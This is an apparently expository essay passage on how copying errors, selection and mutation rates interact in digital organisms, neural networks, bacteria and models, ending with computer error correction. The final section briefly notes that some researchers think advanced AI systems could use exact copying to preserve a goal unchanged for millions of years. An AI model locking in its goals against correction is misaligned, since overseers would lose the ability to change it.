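The ratchet can lead to mutational meltdown if falling fitness also shrinks the population. Programs with more harmful mutations make fewer successful copies. Once they fail to replace themselves, the population shrinks, and a smaller population loses its best remaining genomes more quickly. The two declines reinforce each other until the population dies out. This cannot happen in a simulation that refills the memory to a fixed number of programs every generation, though average fitness can still fall.

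The threshold is still a useful guide for finite populations because the expected time until the best genome disappears rises by several orders of magnitude when the mutation rate drops below it (Musso and Feverati, 2011, *Mutation-selection dynamics and error threshold in an evolutionary model for Turing Machines*).

### Turing machines near their limit

Musso and Feverati also tested the theory with Turing machines, a very different kind of program. A Turing machine is a simple model of a computer that reads and writes symbols on a tape according to a list of rules. In their version, each rule has three entries, which give the symbol to write, the direction to move and the state to enter next. They could identify exactly which part of each program was active by recording which rules it used when it ran.

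Every run began with 300 one-state machines and lasted 50,000 generations. Each machine wrote on a tape of 300 cells, and the target was the binary digits of π. A machine gained a point for each 1 in the right place and lost three for each 1 in the wrong place, so the best possible score was 125, the number of 1s in the target.

In each generation, the simulator added unused rules to some machines, changed entries at random and then compared the machines in pairs. The next generation got two copies of the higher scorer and none of the lower scorer, or one copy of each if their scores were equal. This is external selection, since the machines didn't copy themselves.

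Eigen's argument limits how many active rules selection can maintain in this system. When the best type is rare, each of its machines usually meets a worse one and leaves two copies. The type can maintain its numbers only if, on average, at least half of these copies are free of harmful mutations. Musso and Feverati assumed that any change to an active rule is harmful. If p is the chance of changing an entry, the maximum number of active rules is about ln(2)/(3p), which is Eigen's formula with s = 2 and three entries per rule. The limit is about 31 active rules at the highest mutation rate they used and about 4,700 at the lowest.

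Across 3,740 runs with different settings, machines rarely exceeded the limit. When mutation was frequent and the simulator added rules quickly, they approached it and then nearly stopped improving. Better machines continued to appear, but many soon died out. At low mutation rates, 50,000 generations were not enough to reach the limit. The highest average score, 50.6, came at an intermediate rate of about 3.6 changes per 10,000 entries. Lower rates produced too little variation for selection to act on, while at higher rates the machines could not maintain enough active rules.

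The machines moved towards their limit because higher scores usually required more active rules. Each new rule was another place where a copying error could do damage, but selection depended only on scores, so it favoured longer programs until copying losses cancelled their advantage. The machines also used their rules inefficiently. Three hundred rules are enough to produce any possible output, including a perfect one, but machines that scored 47 used between 131 and 443, and the best score in any run was 70.

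Musso and Feverati argue that other evolving systems will also approach their error threshold if no copying is perfect, better performance brings lower fidelity, and improvements remain reasonably likely. The mathematics supports this within their model, but it is doubtful that better performance brings lower fidelity in other systems, because a lineage may improve by reorganizing its existing code. They also fixed the error rate, so the machines in their model could not evolve more accurate copying.

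### Landscapes without a sharp threshold

Most studies of the error threshold use Eigen's single-peak landscape, in which one genome copies itself best and all its mutants do equally poorly. Wilke objects that many people treat results from this landscape as general predictions. *Rigorous mathematical analysis of the quasispecies model* (2017) also warns that the formula for maximum genome length applies only to this landscape. In others, doubling the length of a genome need not halve the error rate it can tolerate.

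Random variation in fitness values can also spread the threshold over a range of error rates, as *Statistical properties and error threshold of quasispecies on single-peak Gaussian-distributed fitness landscapes* (2015) reports. In that case the range was at most about 0.018 wide, which is modest compared with a threshold of 0.112.

*Linear algebra of the permutation invariant Crow-Kimura model of prebiotic evolution* (2013) gives an example with no sharp transition at all, in which each additional error lowers fitness by the same percentage. Each symbol reaches its own balance between copying error and selection, so the population drifts further from the best genome as the error rate rises, but there is no error rate at which it suddenly loses that genome.

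Wilke's 2005 review went further and argued that a realistic landscape could not have an error threshold, because it would include lethal mutations. On Eigen's single peak, even the worst mutants reproduce, and at high error rates they can displace the original by outnumbering it. Mutants with lethal mutations leave no copies, so they cannot displace it. Wilke relied on a proof by Wagner and Krall, who had studied a chain of genomes in which each could mutate only into the next.

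Takeuchi and Hogeweg (2007) replied with a counterexample in *Error-threshold exists in fitness landscapes with lethal mutants*. They used genomes of 50 binary symbols in which each wrong symbol lowered the reproduction rate by 1%. Without lethal mutants, the population moved away from the best genome gradually as the error rate rose. They then made 95% of the mutant genomes lethal, chosen at random. The population now tolerated a higher error rate, but at a certain rate the best genome's share fell abruptly.

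The threshold returned because one copy can contain several mutations. Copying a genome with one wrong symbol may correct that symbol and introduce an error elsewhere. The offspring still has one wrong symbol and, if it survives, the same fitness as its parent. The best genome has no errors to correct, so mutation harms it more than it harms its rivals. Wagner and Krall's chain did not allow a single copy to replace one error with another. Takeuchi and Hogeweg also found a threshold in simulations of about 100,000 individuals, at a somewhat lower error rate than in the infinite population.

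In a published response, Wilke accepted the counterexample but maintained that whether a threshold exists, and where, depends on the landscape. Takeuchi and Hogeweg agree that a threshold can be absent, but they found that its absence offers little protection, because the population still stopped clustering around the best genome at error rates far below those of completely random copying. In the landscape with lethal mutants, longer genomes also needed more accurate copying of each symbol, although the requirement did not follow Eigen's simple formula.

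## Why selection favours fewer copying errors, even at the cost of adaptation

In most of the experiments and calculations so far, researchers set the error rate. Ray chose it for Tierra, and Musso and Feverati fixed it for their Turing machines. But copying accuracy can be inherited. Bacteria have genes for repairing copying errors, and a self-copying program could contain instructions that check each copy. If lineages differ in such genes or instructions, the error rate evolves like any other trait.

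### What harmful mutations cost

Take a large population that reproduces without sex, and suppose that every mutation is harmful and that none restores the original genome. Let p be the share of individuals without any harmful mutations, W₀ their fitness and W̄ the average fitness of the population. Each of these individuals leaves W₀ offspring, of which a fraction e^(−U) have no new mutation. Their share in the next generation is therefore:

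**p′ = p × W₀e^(−U) / W̄**

When selection and mutation are in balance, the share stays the same, so p′ equals p and the average fitness must be:

**W̄ = W₀e^(−U)**

If W₀ is 1, average fitness falls to e^(−U), so the mutation load is 1 − e^(−U), as Wilke described. According to *Phenotypic Mutation Rates and the Abundance of Abnormal Proteins in Yeast*, the geneticist J. B. S. Haldane was the first to point out that this result does not depend on how harmful each mutation is. Baer (2008), in *Does Mutation Rate Depend on Itself?*, notes that the result also holds for sexual populations, as long as mutations do not change each other's effects.

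A lineage with a lower U therefore has a lower load. Suppose that U is 0.10 in most of the population, which gives an average fitness of 0.905. A new variant copies itself no faster than its competitors but halves U to 0.05, so more of its descendants are free of damage and its average fitness settles at 0.951. The variant then grows by about 5% per generation relative to the rest of the population (0.951/0.905 = 1.051). At that rate, it goes from 1 in 1,000 to half the population in about 140 generations.

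This calculation assumes that the variant's founder had no harmful mutations, which its descendants would inherit. *Fixation probability of rare nonmutator and evolution of mutation rates* (James and Jain, 2016) shows that even a variant with almost no copying errors can spread only if its founder has fewer harmful mutations than average. The variant that halves U still makes some errors, so its founder must have even fewer. If each mutation lowers fitness by 1%, the average individual has ten, but the founder can have at most four, and only about 3% of the population has so few. If each mutation halves fitness, 82% of individuals have none. More accurate copying therefore spreads more readily when each mutation does more harm, although the total load is the same.

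### The reduction principle

In the 1970s and 1980s, Uri Liberman, Marcus Feldman and others showed that this advantage does not depend on the details of the example. Their result, the reduction principle, concerns a gene that changes the mutation rate of other genes. In a population where selection and mutation are in balance, a new variant of this gene spreads if it lowers the mutation rate and disappears if it raises it. *Evolutionarily stable strategy analysis and its links to demography and genetics* concludes that only the lowest possible rate, typically zero, is safe from replacement by another.

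The principle has four main conditions:

- The population is so large that chance has no effect.
- Selection stays constant, and the population has had time to come close to the balance.
- The gene that changes the mutation rate has no other effect on fitness.
- It multiplies the probabilities of all mutations by the same factor.

*Unified reduction principle for the evolution of mutation, migration, and recombination* (Altenberg, Liberman and Feldman, 2017) proved the principle for any number of gene variants and for sexual populations in which the gene can become separated from the genes it affects.

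Altenberg (2009), in *An Evolutionary Reduction Principle for Mutation Rates at Multiple Loci*, relaxed the fourth condition. If a gene changes the rates at several places in the genome separately, some rates can rise as long as others fall enough to compensate. The principle does not apply to places that don't affect fitness. Altenberg also found that the advantage is greatest for a variant that ends mutation altogether, which in the example above would gain about 10.5% per generation.

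The principle has known exceptions. When a gene controls only one source of variation while another continues, selection can favour more of the variation it controls. The best-studied case is recombination, the mixing of parents' genes, in the presence of mutation. Holsinger and Feldman (1983), in *Modifiers of mutation rate*, found that the principle can also fail when every individual fertilizes itself. Neither exception applies to a program that copies itself whole and whose only source of variation is copying error.

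The second condition matters most for such programs. A population in balance has already found the best genome within its reach, so it has nothing to gain from further copying errors. The principle does not apply to a population that is still improving.

### When an error-prone lineage spreads

Biologists call a lineage with an unusually high error rate a mutator. Most of its extra mutations are harmful, but it also produces more of the rare beneficial ones. One population of the bacterium *E. coli* in a long-running experiment had 150 times the normal mutation rate. A mutator with that rate would produce about half of all new beneficial mutations when it made up only 1 in 150 of the population. If one of those mutations gives a large enough advantage, its carriers take over, and the high error rate spreads with them. *The Fixation Probability of Rare Mutators in Finite Asexual Populations*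 (Wylie, Ghim and colleagues, 2009) cites several experiments in which mutators took over because of the beneficial mutations they had produced, not because a high error rate was itself an advantage.

A gene that raises the error rate can spread along with a beneficial mutation mainly in populations that reproduce asexually. In a sexual population, recombination soon separates the two, and the mutation can then spread without the gene. A self-copying program passes on its whole genome, so the two stay together.

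Mutators also need possible improvements to find. A population near the best genome has few, but a change in the environment can create more. *Mutation Size Optimizes Speciation in an Evolutionary Model* describes Earl and Deem's simulations of evolving proteins in a periodically changing environment. When the changes were faster or larger, selection favoured swapping whole segments over changing single positions.

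The rise is usually temporary because, once the population has adapted, the mutator's beneficial mutations become scarce while its harmful ones continue. Any variant that copies more accurately then has the advantage described above. James and Jain cite two experiments in which mutation rates later fell, by about half in two lineages of the *E. coli* population and almost fourfold in two experimental lines of yeast.

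The return to accurate copying can be slow. About one *E. coli* bacterium in a million becomes a mutator each generation, because damage to any of several repair genes can cause the change. The reverse change is probably rarer, since it has to restore a lost function.

### Mutation rates that evolve in Avida

A mutation rate that is too high for a population at equilibrium can still be too low for one with much room to improve. Clune, Misevic and colleagues (2008), in *Natural Selection Fails to Optimize Mutation Rates for Long-Term Adaptation*, measured how far the evolved rate can be from the most useful one. They used 3,600 digital organisms in Avida, each with 100 instructions, and rewarded 77 logical operations. Each operation that a program performed doubled its speed. No population ever evolved the ability to perform all 77, so improvements were always possible.

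The first experiments compared 15 fixed mutation rates, from 0.00001 to 10 mutations per copy, with 50 runs of about 15,000 generations at each rate. Final fitness was highest at about 4.6 mutations per copy. At that rate, only about 1 in 100 offspring was an exact copy, which populations could probably tolerate because many of the mutations did little harm.

They then let the rate evolve. At each replication, an offspring had a 50% chance of inheriting a slightly higher or lower rate than its parent's. Some populations began at 10 mutations per copy and others at 0.001:

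| Mutation rate | Typical final fitness (ancestor = 1) |
|---|---|
| Fixed at 4.6 | 280 trillion |
| Evolving, starting at 10 | 41,000 |
| Evolving, starting at 0.001 | 17 |

In the populations that began with an error rate of 10, the rate fell below the most useful value and kept falling. In those that began at 0.001, it rose for a while, as the mutator argument predicts, but stayed at less than a hundredth of the most useful value.

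Clune and colleagues ran direct contests in which two kinds of program shared a world and were identical except that one made 4.6 errors per copy and the other made none. In all 50 runs, the error-free programs drove the others extinct in fewer than 40 generations. Programs with 1.0 or 2.2 errors per copy also won every contest against those with 4.6, in fewer than 800 generations. The benefit of a high rate came too late to affect these contests. In the fixed-rate runs, the lowest rate gave the highest fitness for the first 50 generations, and the rate of 4.6 moved ahead only after about generation 230.

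### Why rugged landscapes make the problem worse

Clune and colleagues suspected that the delay depended on the shape of the fitness landscape. On a smooth landscape, single mutations can lead step by step to the best genome. A rugged landscape has several peaks separated by valleys, so a lineage may have to become less fit before it can become fitter. Avida's landscape is rugged, and nobody can remove its valleys for comparison, so the researchers built a simpler version. Its genomes had ten symbols of two kinds, and fitness depended only on how many of each there were. The favoured kind changed every 300 generations. The system copied the genomes, so they were no longer self-copying programs.

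With no fitness valley, or a narrow one, mutation rates evolved close to the most useful rate, and fitness was slightly higher than at the best fixed rate. As valleys widened, the most useful rate rose but the rate that evolved fell, until the two were orders of magnitude apart.

A further test measured the effect of waiting for an improvement. On a landscape with a wide valley, lineages with the most useful error rate, 0.24, competed against lineages with a rate of 0.06. When every genome began on the lower peak, the more accurate lineage took over in 24 of 250 runs. When one genome with the higher rate began on the far side of the valley, so that the improvement was already present, the more accurate lineage never took over.

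Even with the wait, the more accurate lineage usually lost. It needed to win only occasionally, because every change of season brought another wait and another chance to take over. Each takeover lowered the population's mutation rate, so the next improvement took longer to appear and even more accurate lineages had more time to spread.

Mutation rates can also rise in asexual populations. Gerrish and colleagues had predicted that they could keep rising, as each mutator gave rise to a stronger one, until the population died out. Clune and colleagues reply that this prediction appears to assume a smooth fitness landscape. Their experiments give the reply some support, since rates fell on rugged landscapes under every variation they tried, including one in which mutations were more likely to raise the rate than lower it. They did not test other population sizes, though, and population size could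 affect how easily a lineage crosses a fitness valley.

Programmers who use evolution to solve problems have long tried to let mutation rates adjust themselves. This worked on simple problems, but on complex ones the rates tended to settle too low, which the results also explain. For long-term improvement on a complex problem, a high rate fixed by the experimenter will often do better.

### Neural networks that copy their own genomes

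In the Avida experiments, the simulator produced the errors at the rate stored with each program. In *Self-replicating artificial neural networks give rise to universal evolutionary dynamics*, Shvartzman and Ram (2024) wanted the errors to come from the replicator itself, so they used neural networks, which learn a task from examples by adjusting their weights.

Each network's genome was a string of 100 bits. A separate, unchanging network translated the string into Python code for building and training the new network. The new network then learned from scratch to recognize handwritten digits and to reproduce strings of bits. After training, it received its own genome and had to reproduce it. Any bit it got wrong became a mutation in its offspring, which inherited the genome but not the weights. Networks that recognized digits more accurately left more offspring, but offspring died if their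 code did not run.

The genome also contained a number that set how training effort was divided between copying and recognizing digits. Copying accuracy could therefore evolve, but more effort on copying left less for recognizing digits.

The main experiment followed 1,000 networks for 6,000 generations. In the first 15 generations, the average network made between 2 and 7 errors per copy. By the last 500, the average was 0.04, 175 times lower than the initial value. Much of the early fall came from mutants that shifted training effort towards copying, which the first network had neglected. Some later mutants copied better but were slightly less accurate on the digits. In two cases, the error rate fell by 1.8% to 13%, while accuracy on the digits fell by 0.01% to 0.07%.

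One mutator appeared in generation 805, when a single mutation moved a layer of the network from copying to digit recognition. Accuracy on the digits rose from 93% to 96%, but copying errors rose from fewer than 0.02 to 5.5 per copy, and only about 6% of the mutator's offspring had code that ran. One surviving offspring had six new mutations, which together undid the change and restored accurate copying, so the high error rate lasted for one generation. Three of the six mutations later spread through the whole population and became permanent.

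Average fitness rose during the experiment even as the error rate fell, so having fewer errors did not visibly hinder adaptation. But the researchers did not compare the population with one whose error rate stayed high, and only one population ran for the full 6,000 generations. The experiment is better evidence that selection can reduce errors that arise inside a replicator than that this reduction leaves adaptation unharmed.

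### Why organisms never reach zero

Even if selection favours ever more accurate copying, organisms still make errors, partly because accuracy takes resources. Baer notes that accurate copying of DNA takes energy and involves the products of dozens or hundreds of genes. He describes an experiment by Agrawal and Wang in which female fruit flies had to repair damaged DNA from sperm. Lethal mutations were 30% more frequent in DNA that had passed through poorly fed females than through well-fed ones. This suggests that flies with fewer resources use a less accurate form of repair that requires less energy, though the experiment did not measure the rate of natural mutations. Selection stops favouring further improvements in accuracy when the resources they require reduce fitness more than the prevented errors would.

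The other reason is chance. The biologist Michael Lynch proposed that populations reach a drift barrier, where the remaining benefit of better copying is too small for selection to act on. A variant with no effect on fitness has a 1 in N chance of eventually taking over a population of N individuals. If mutations are severe, a variant that lowers U has a chance of about twice the reduction in U, according to the formula that James and Jain use. Halving U from 0.10 to 0.05 gives the variant a 10% chance. Halving U from 0.001 to 0.0005 gives it a 1 in 1,000 chance, the same as a variant with no effect on fitness in a population of 1,000. In a population of a million, selection could continue to lower U until it was about a thousand times smaller.

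Comparisons between species fit this pattern. In data from Sung, Lynch and colleagues, species with populations ten times larger tend to have mutation rates about five times lower among bacteria and other prokaryotes, and about eight times lower among organisms whose cells have a nucleus. James and Jain argue that mutation rates should fall more steeply with population size in small populations than in large ones, so a single trend line may be too simple.

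Neither limit necessarily applies to a program. The drift barrier stops a series of ever smaller reductions in the error rate, but a program may be able to reach zero in one step. If a variant of the networks cut their error rate from 0.04 to zero in one step, and most errors were severely harmful, it would have about an 8% chance of taking over, compared with 0.1% for a variant with no advantage. Accurate copying can also require negligible extra resources. Hintze (2026), in *Self-Replicating Language Models*, points out that copying a model's weight file is exact and takes few resources.

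Whether a program can eliminate its copying errors depends on where they come from. In Tierra, the simulator flips bits whatever the program does, and Shvartzman and Ram's networks had to learn to copy with limited training. A program that controls its own copying faces neither obstacle. If its error rate reaches zero, the change is also harder to reverse than in bacteria, where accurate lineages still occasionally produce mutators. A program that makes no errors cannot produce a descendant that makes them, so variation can return only from outside the lineage.

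## How a lineage can keep one part fixed and vary another

Accurate copying and improvement conflict most when one error rate applies to a whole genome. A lineage can reduce this conflict by protecting part of what it inherits and letting something else vary. It can confine mutations to a few places, keep a spare copy of a gene, tolerate mutations that change its code but not its behaviour, or leave some details for each individual to learn.

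### High mutation rates in a few places

In some bacteria that live in animal hosts, a few genes mutate far more often than the rest. In 1994, Moxon, Rainey, Nowak and Lenski called these genes contingency loci and contrasted them with genes in which mutation is constrained. According to *Selective and non‐selective bottlenecks*, the constrained genes include those with core functions in metabolism and replication.

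Many contingency loci contain a run of one repeated DNA letter, such as a row of Gs. Copying often adds or drops a letter in such a run. Cells read genes in groups of three letters, so one extra letter garbles everything after it and can switch the gene off. A later copying error in the same run can restore its original length and switch the gene back on. *Mutation bias and adaptation in bacteria* explains that this reversible switching suits environments that change back and forth, and that bacteria typically have these switches in genes for surface structures, such as those that attach them to a host.

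An average bacterial gene mutates about once in a billion divisions, but *Genomic and Global Approaches to Unravelling How Hypermutable Sequences Influence Bacterial Pathogenesis* gives rates of up to one in a thousand for contingency loci. In a bacterium with 4,000 genes, ten that mutate at the higher rate would add only 0.01 mutations per copy, so 99% of copies would have no mutation in those ten. If all 4,000 genes mutated that often, each copy would have four mutations on average, and only about 2% of copies would have none.

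In cholera bacteria infecting rabbits, mutations in a run of Gs disabled the gene *tcpH*, which helps control the genes that cause disease, at a frequency of about 1 in 10,000. The mutants grew better in culture. *Genome-Wide Biases in the Rate and Molecular Spectrum of Spontaneous Mutations* reports a speculative suggestion that they might also do better after leaving the host.

This kind of switch only chooses between settings that the genome already contains. Ten on-off genes allow 1,024 combinations, none of which includes a new gene. If the environment stopped changing, switching would only do harm, and selection would favour more stable runs. Hintze's self-replicating language model is similarly divided into fixed and variable parts, since mutation changes only its controller.

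### A spare copy

If a copying error duplicates a stretch of code, one copy can keep doing the old job while the other changes and may take on a new function. The bacterium *Neisseria* also uses spare copies. It has silent, partial copies of a gene for a surface protein, and it inserts pieces of them into the working gene, which produces a great many variants.

A fully working duplicate usually has little time to gain a useful new function. Suppose that each of two copies has a 1% chance per generation of a mutation that disables it. Losing one copy does no harm, so selection does not prevent it, and it happens after about 50 generations on average. The lineage then depends on the remaining copy, as it did before the duplication. If mutations that create a useful new function are a hundred times rarer than disabling ones, about 99 of every 100 duplicated pairs will lose a working copy before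 either copy gains such a function.

The duplicate also takes time to copy. Repeating a 20-instruction routine in an 80-instruction program gives the program 25% more instructions to copy. Selection for shorter programs will tend to remove the extra code unless it soon gains the program more processor time or the system offsets the disadvantage of length.

### Mutations that change the code but not the behaviour

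Robustness also keeps the old function intact, but it needs no second copy, because some mutations change the code without changing the behaviour. Masel and Trotter (2010), in *Robustness and Evolvability*, call the variation that builds up this way cryptic.

Wagner (2012), in *The role of robustness in phenotypic adaptation and innovation*, argues that robustness to mutation can help a lineage adapt, even though a program that few mutations can affect also has few that can improve it. He explains that genomes with the same behaviour form large connected networks. A lineage can move through such a network by harmless mutations and reach a genome from which one more mutation produces something new.

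*Mutational robustness can facilitate adaptation* (Draghi, Parsons and colleagues, 2010) works out when this benefit outweighs the drawback. In the model, a share q of mutations is harmless, so q measures robustness. Every other mutation changes the behaviour to one of K types that the genome can reach, out of P types in total. A harmless mutation gives the genome a new random set of K types. All the alternatives are lethal at first. Then the environment changes and one of them becomes the best. The researchers calculate the average wait until that type appears.

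In a population of 10,000 where one copy in a thousand has a mutation, ten mutations arise per generation. If there are 100 alternative types and every genome can reach all of them, robustness only delays the appearance of a particular type. The average wait is about 10 generations when no mutations are neutral and 100 when 90% are.

If each genome can reach only 5 of the 100 types, one genome in 20 is a single mutation away from the new best type. A population with no harmless mutations cannot spread to other genomes, so it may never reach that type. Raising q from 0.5 to 0.9 increases the number of new genomes within reach of that type from 0.25 to 0.45 per generation. But it lowers the chance that an offspring of such a genome has the right mutation from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 50,000. Adaptation is therefore fastest at an intermediate level of robustness, and that level is higher when each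 genome can reach a smaller share of the types.

The benefit is smaller in large populations and at high mutation rates, which already produce plenty of variation. Draghi and colleagues simulated the folding of RNA molecules 40 letters long to see whether the main condition for this benefit was realistic. A typical molecule could reach about 19 other shapes by a single mutation, out of more than 60,000. Adaptation was again fastest at intermediate robustness.

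The model measures only the time until the improvement first appears, but a new mutation still has to spread. In *The effect of genetic robustness on evolvability in digital organisms*, Elena and Sanjuán (2008) measured the whole process in Avida. High mutation rates select for robustness, as survival of the flattest predicts, so they evolved 180 populations under different mutation rates and population sizes. They kept the 62 resulting programs that could perform all four rewarded operations. In the most fragile program, 10% of mutations were harmless, compared with 40% in the most robust, though the two had similar fitness.

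Elena and Sanjuán then rewarded four more operations and started 50 populations from each of these two programs. At 0.3 mutations per copy, the fragile program's descendants were ahead for about 50 generations before the robust program's descendants overtook them. At 0.03 mutations per copy, the robust program's descendants took about 650 generations to move ahead.

The early delay is surprising because beneficial mutations were more common in the robust program. Elena and Sanjuán suggest that harmful mutations caused the delay. These were milder in the robust program, so selection removed them more slowly. A beneficial mutation can then fail to spread because it appears in a genome that already carries harmful ones.

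The long-term advantage was less clear in other tests. Across all 62 programs, the correlation between robustness and adaptation to the eight-operation environment eventually became positive at every mutation rate, but it settled at only 0.10 to 0.17. Correlations this small could easily arise by chance in a sample this size. In an environment that rewarded 77 operations, the correlation stayed negative at the lowest and highest mutation rates. The comparison of the two extreme programs is therefore better evidence that robustness can help than that it usually does.

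Other systems also give mixed results. McBride, Ogbunugafor and Turner (2008), in *Robustness promotes evolvability of thermotolerance in an RNA virus*, found that virus populations founded by robust clones evolved greater heat resistance than those founded by fragile ones. By contrast, *Robustness to Faults Promotes Evolvability* describes evolved digital circuits in which about 95% of mutations were harmless. These circuits were less evolvable than ones that had evolved while their components sometimes failed. Very high robustness would slow adaptation in Draghi and colleagues' model too.

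### Learning from a faithfully copied genome

Variation can also arise within an individual's lifetime, when the individual tries different behaviours and keeps one that works while its genome stays the same. Its offspring do not inherit what it learned, but its success affects how many offspring it has. In 1896, the psychologist James Mark Baldwin proposed that learning could guide evolution in this way, and biologists now call this the Baldwin effect. *Cooperation as well as learning* (2024) explains that learning gives value to a partial set of the required genes, which would otherwise be useless.

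*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) describes a simple model of the effect. Each of 1,000 individuals has a neural network with 20 connections, which is useful only if all 20 are set correctly. Each connection has its own gene, which can be 1 (fixed at the correct setting), 0 (fixed at the wrong setting) or ? (left to learning). At the start, half of the genes are ?, a quarter are 1 and a quarter are 0.

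An individual gets up to 1,000 random guesses at the settings of its ? genes. If it finds the correct combination after i guesses, its fitness is:

**F = 1 + 19 × (1,000 − i) / 1,000**

An individual that never finds the correct combination has a fitness of 1. One whose genes are all 1 needs no guesses and has a fitness of 20.

Without learning, each gene would be either 1 or 0, and about one random genome in a million would be completely correct. A population of 1,000 would have roughly a 0.1% chance of containing one. With learning, an individual can succeed as long as it has no 0s, which is true of about 3 in 1,000. These individuals have an average of 13 genes set to "?", and some individuals guess all of them correctly. The first generation therefore has about a 43% chance of containing at least one individual that succeeds.

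Once individuals start to succeed, selection favours genomes that leave less to learning:

| ? genes (all others are 1) | Chance of success in 1,000 guesses | Average fitness |
|---|---|---|
| 13 | 11% | 2.1 |
| 10 | 62% | 7.9 |
| 9 | 86% | 11.6 |
| 5 | Almost 100% | 19.4 |
| 0 | 100% | 20.0 |

Learning turns a single spike of fitness into a slope. In Hinton and Nowlan's simulation, the 0s soon disappeared, and after 50 generations an average individual had eleven 1s and nine ?s. The slope flattens near the top, where replacing the last five ?s raises fitness by only 3%. Turney's *How to Shift Bias* describes Harvey's 500-generation run, in which the ?s continued to decline but never vanished because mutation kept producing them.

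Hinton and Nowlan reported that evolution without learning never solved the problem. They argued that even if a correct genome appeared, mating would break it up before it could spread. Santos, Szathmáry and Fontanari (2014), in *Phenotypic Plasticity, the Baldwin Effect, and the Speeding up of Evolution*, showed that this argument was wrong. Under Hinton and Nowlan's own rules for mating, a correct genome in a large population leaves about two correct offspring. Without learning, the correct genome took over within 150 generations in 14 of 100 runs with 1,000 individuals. With 100,000 individuals, it took over in an average of 28 generations.

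Santos and colleagues also point out that the result depends heavily on the chosen numbers. An average individual starts with ten ?s, which allow 1,024 combinations, and has 1,000 guesses. With 30 genes and the same number of guesses, even a very large population of learners would need more than 1,000 generations.

Their reply shows that learning is unnecessary in this model, but it can still save effort. A thousand learners make up to a million guesses per generation, and about 100,000 individuals without learning do equally well. Learning therefore takes less effort if a guess requires less than a tenth of the effort of producing and testing another individual. Hinton and Nowlan expected guesses to take much less effort in nature. Mating is not an obstacle for a self-copying program, but a correct genome still has to arise.

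Learning cannot repair a gene that fixes the wrong setting, and it works only if the individual can recognize success. Each generation also has to learn again, as Shvartzman and Ram's networks did.

### Whether self-copying is enough

All these methods assume a replicator that can change and still reproduce. The handwritten programs that start most Avida experiments can do this. In *Does self-replication imply evolvability?*, LaBar, Adami and Hintze (2015) asked whether self-copying programs that arise by chance can evolve too.

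LaBar and colleagues generated 3 billion random Avida programs, a third of them 8 instructions long, a third 15 and a third 30. They kept a program only if it could reproduce and its offspring could too, which left 170. With mutation turned off, all six of the shortest programs copied themselves exactly, but none of the longer ones did. The longer ones contained faulty copying code that changed each offspring in the same predictable way, usually by making it shorter. The researchers call such programs proto-replicators because their descendants can become exact copiers.

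In 1,000 generations of selection for copying speed alone, most of the 170 programs more than doubled their fitness. About 3% did not, and the researchers classed these as evolutionarily sterile. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, since a program that starts out fast has less room to improve. The researchers then rewarded nine logical operations and started ten populations from each 15-instruction program. All 58 random replicators evolved a new operation in at least one population. The handwritten ancestor did worst, evolving new operations in only one of its ten populations.

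In a follow-up, *Evolvability Tradeoffs in Emergent Digital Replicators* (2016), LaBar, Hintze and Adami fixed the genome length at 15 and found 75 replicators among a billion random programs. All but one, a hybrid, belonged to two classes, which the researchers named hc and fg after pairs of instructions in their code. An fg program runs its copying loop about 15 times to reach the right place in memory before it starts copying, while the fittest hc programs jump straight there. With a five-instruction loop that contains one copy instruction, an hc program needs 85 steps to reproduce and an fg program needs 160.

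Copying was also easier to improve in the hc class. Its loop is at the end of the genome and can expand into neighbouring code. Two more copy instructions would reduce the 85 steps to 43. The fg loop is at the beginning, and expanding it takes at least two mutations. As expected, the programs that became the fastest copiers came from the hc class. The fg class was better at gaining new operations, as ten populations from each replicator showed:

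| Replicators that gained a new operation | hc (62 in total) | fg (12 in total) |
|---|---|---|
| In every population | 1 | 7 |
| In at least one population | 26 | 10 |
| In at least one, after 1,000 generations of selection for speed | 7 | 10 |

The last row is the strongest evidence for a trade-off, because it compares the same replicators before and after they improved their copying. LaBar and colleagues explain that each improvement to an hc program's copying code took up a position that could no longer change without loss. The fg programs gained fewer such improvements, so they had more positions where harmless mutations could accumulate and later contribute to a new operation.

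The trade-off may be weaker when genomes can grow. In the 2015 study, where length could change, every random 15-instruction replicator gained an operation at least once. But the populations were also almost three times larger, so the extra space in the genome may not be the whole explanation.

Contingency loci, duplication, robustness and learning all require variation to fall where it does not break the copying machinery. A bacterium can tolerate a surface gene that fails in one copy out of a thousand, but the same failure rate in every gene it needs for copying DNA would be disastrous. A duplicated copying routine can change safely only while the other copy works. Mutations that stop a program from copying itself cannot accumulate as hidden variation, and a learner that damaged its own copying code would have no offspring, however useful its discoveries. The copying code can still change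 if it works after every step, as it did in the hc programs, but a lineage that uses all its space for copying has no room to build anything else.

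## Exact digital copying and the long-term future

Digital organisms cannot avoid the copying errors their simulator makes. Ordinary computers can compare a copy with its original and repair any differences, which makes copying so reliable that random errors might not change a file in millions of years. Some researchers think advanced AI systems could use this error correction to preserve a goal, or a whole institution, for about as long.

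### How computers remove copying errors

If each copying of a one-gigabyte file (8 billion bits) flips each bit with probability 10^−15, only about one copy in 125,000 contains a new error. This error rate is so far below the error threshold that selection could easily maintain a genome of this length. If nothing removes errors and the computer makes every copy from the previous one, then after a trillion copyings each bit has about a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, and the file contains about 8 million errors.

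The simplest protection is to keep three copies. After each round of copying, the computer compares them bit by bit and sets all three to the majority value. This fails only if two copies have the same bit wrong in the same round, which has a probability of about 3 × (10^−15)², or 3 × 10^−30. Over 8 billion bits and a trillion rounds, the expected number of errors is about 2 in 100 million. The computer has to vote often, though, because a vote cannot repair a bit that has already gone wrong in two copies:

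| When the computer takes a vote | Expected errors after a trillion copyings |
|---|---|
| Never (one copy) | 8,000,000 |
| Once, at the end | 24,000 |
| After every billion copyings | 24 |
| After every million copyings | 0.024 |
| After every copying | 0.000000024 |

A checksum, a short number calculated from the whole file, takes up much less space than two extra copies. Almost any change to the file changes the checksum, so a computer with the correct checksum can reject a faulty copy and make another, as long as it still has a good original. If a damaged file could match a 32-bit checksum only by chance, about one in 4.3 billion would pass. A trillion copies would include about 8 million faulty ones, so the chance that any of them passed would be about 1 in 500. Rejecting bad copies is a form of purifying selection, but a checksum also guards against changes to bits that do nothing.

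Error-correcting codes can repair a file without a second copy. In the Hamming code, an early example, the computer stores three check bits with every four bits of data, a, b, c and d. It sets check bit 1 so that there is an even number of 1s among that bit, a, b and d. Check bit 2 does the same for a, c and d, and check bit 3 for b, c and d. If a flips, checks 1 and 2 fail. If b flips, checks 1 and 3 fail, and if c flips, checks 2 and 3 fail. If d flips, all three fail. If a check bit itself flips, only its own check fails. Each single-bit error therefore produces a different pattern of failed checks, which the computer uses to find the wrong bit and flip it back.

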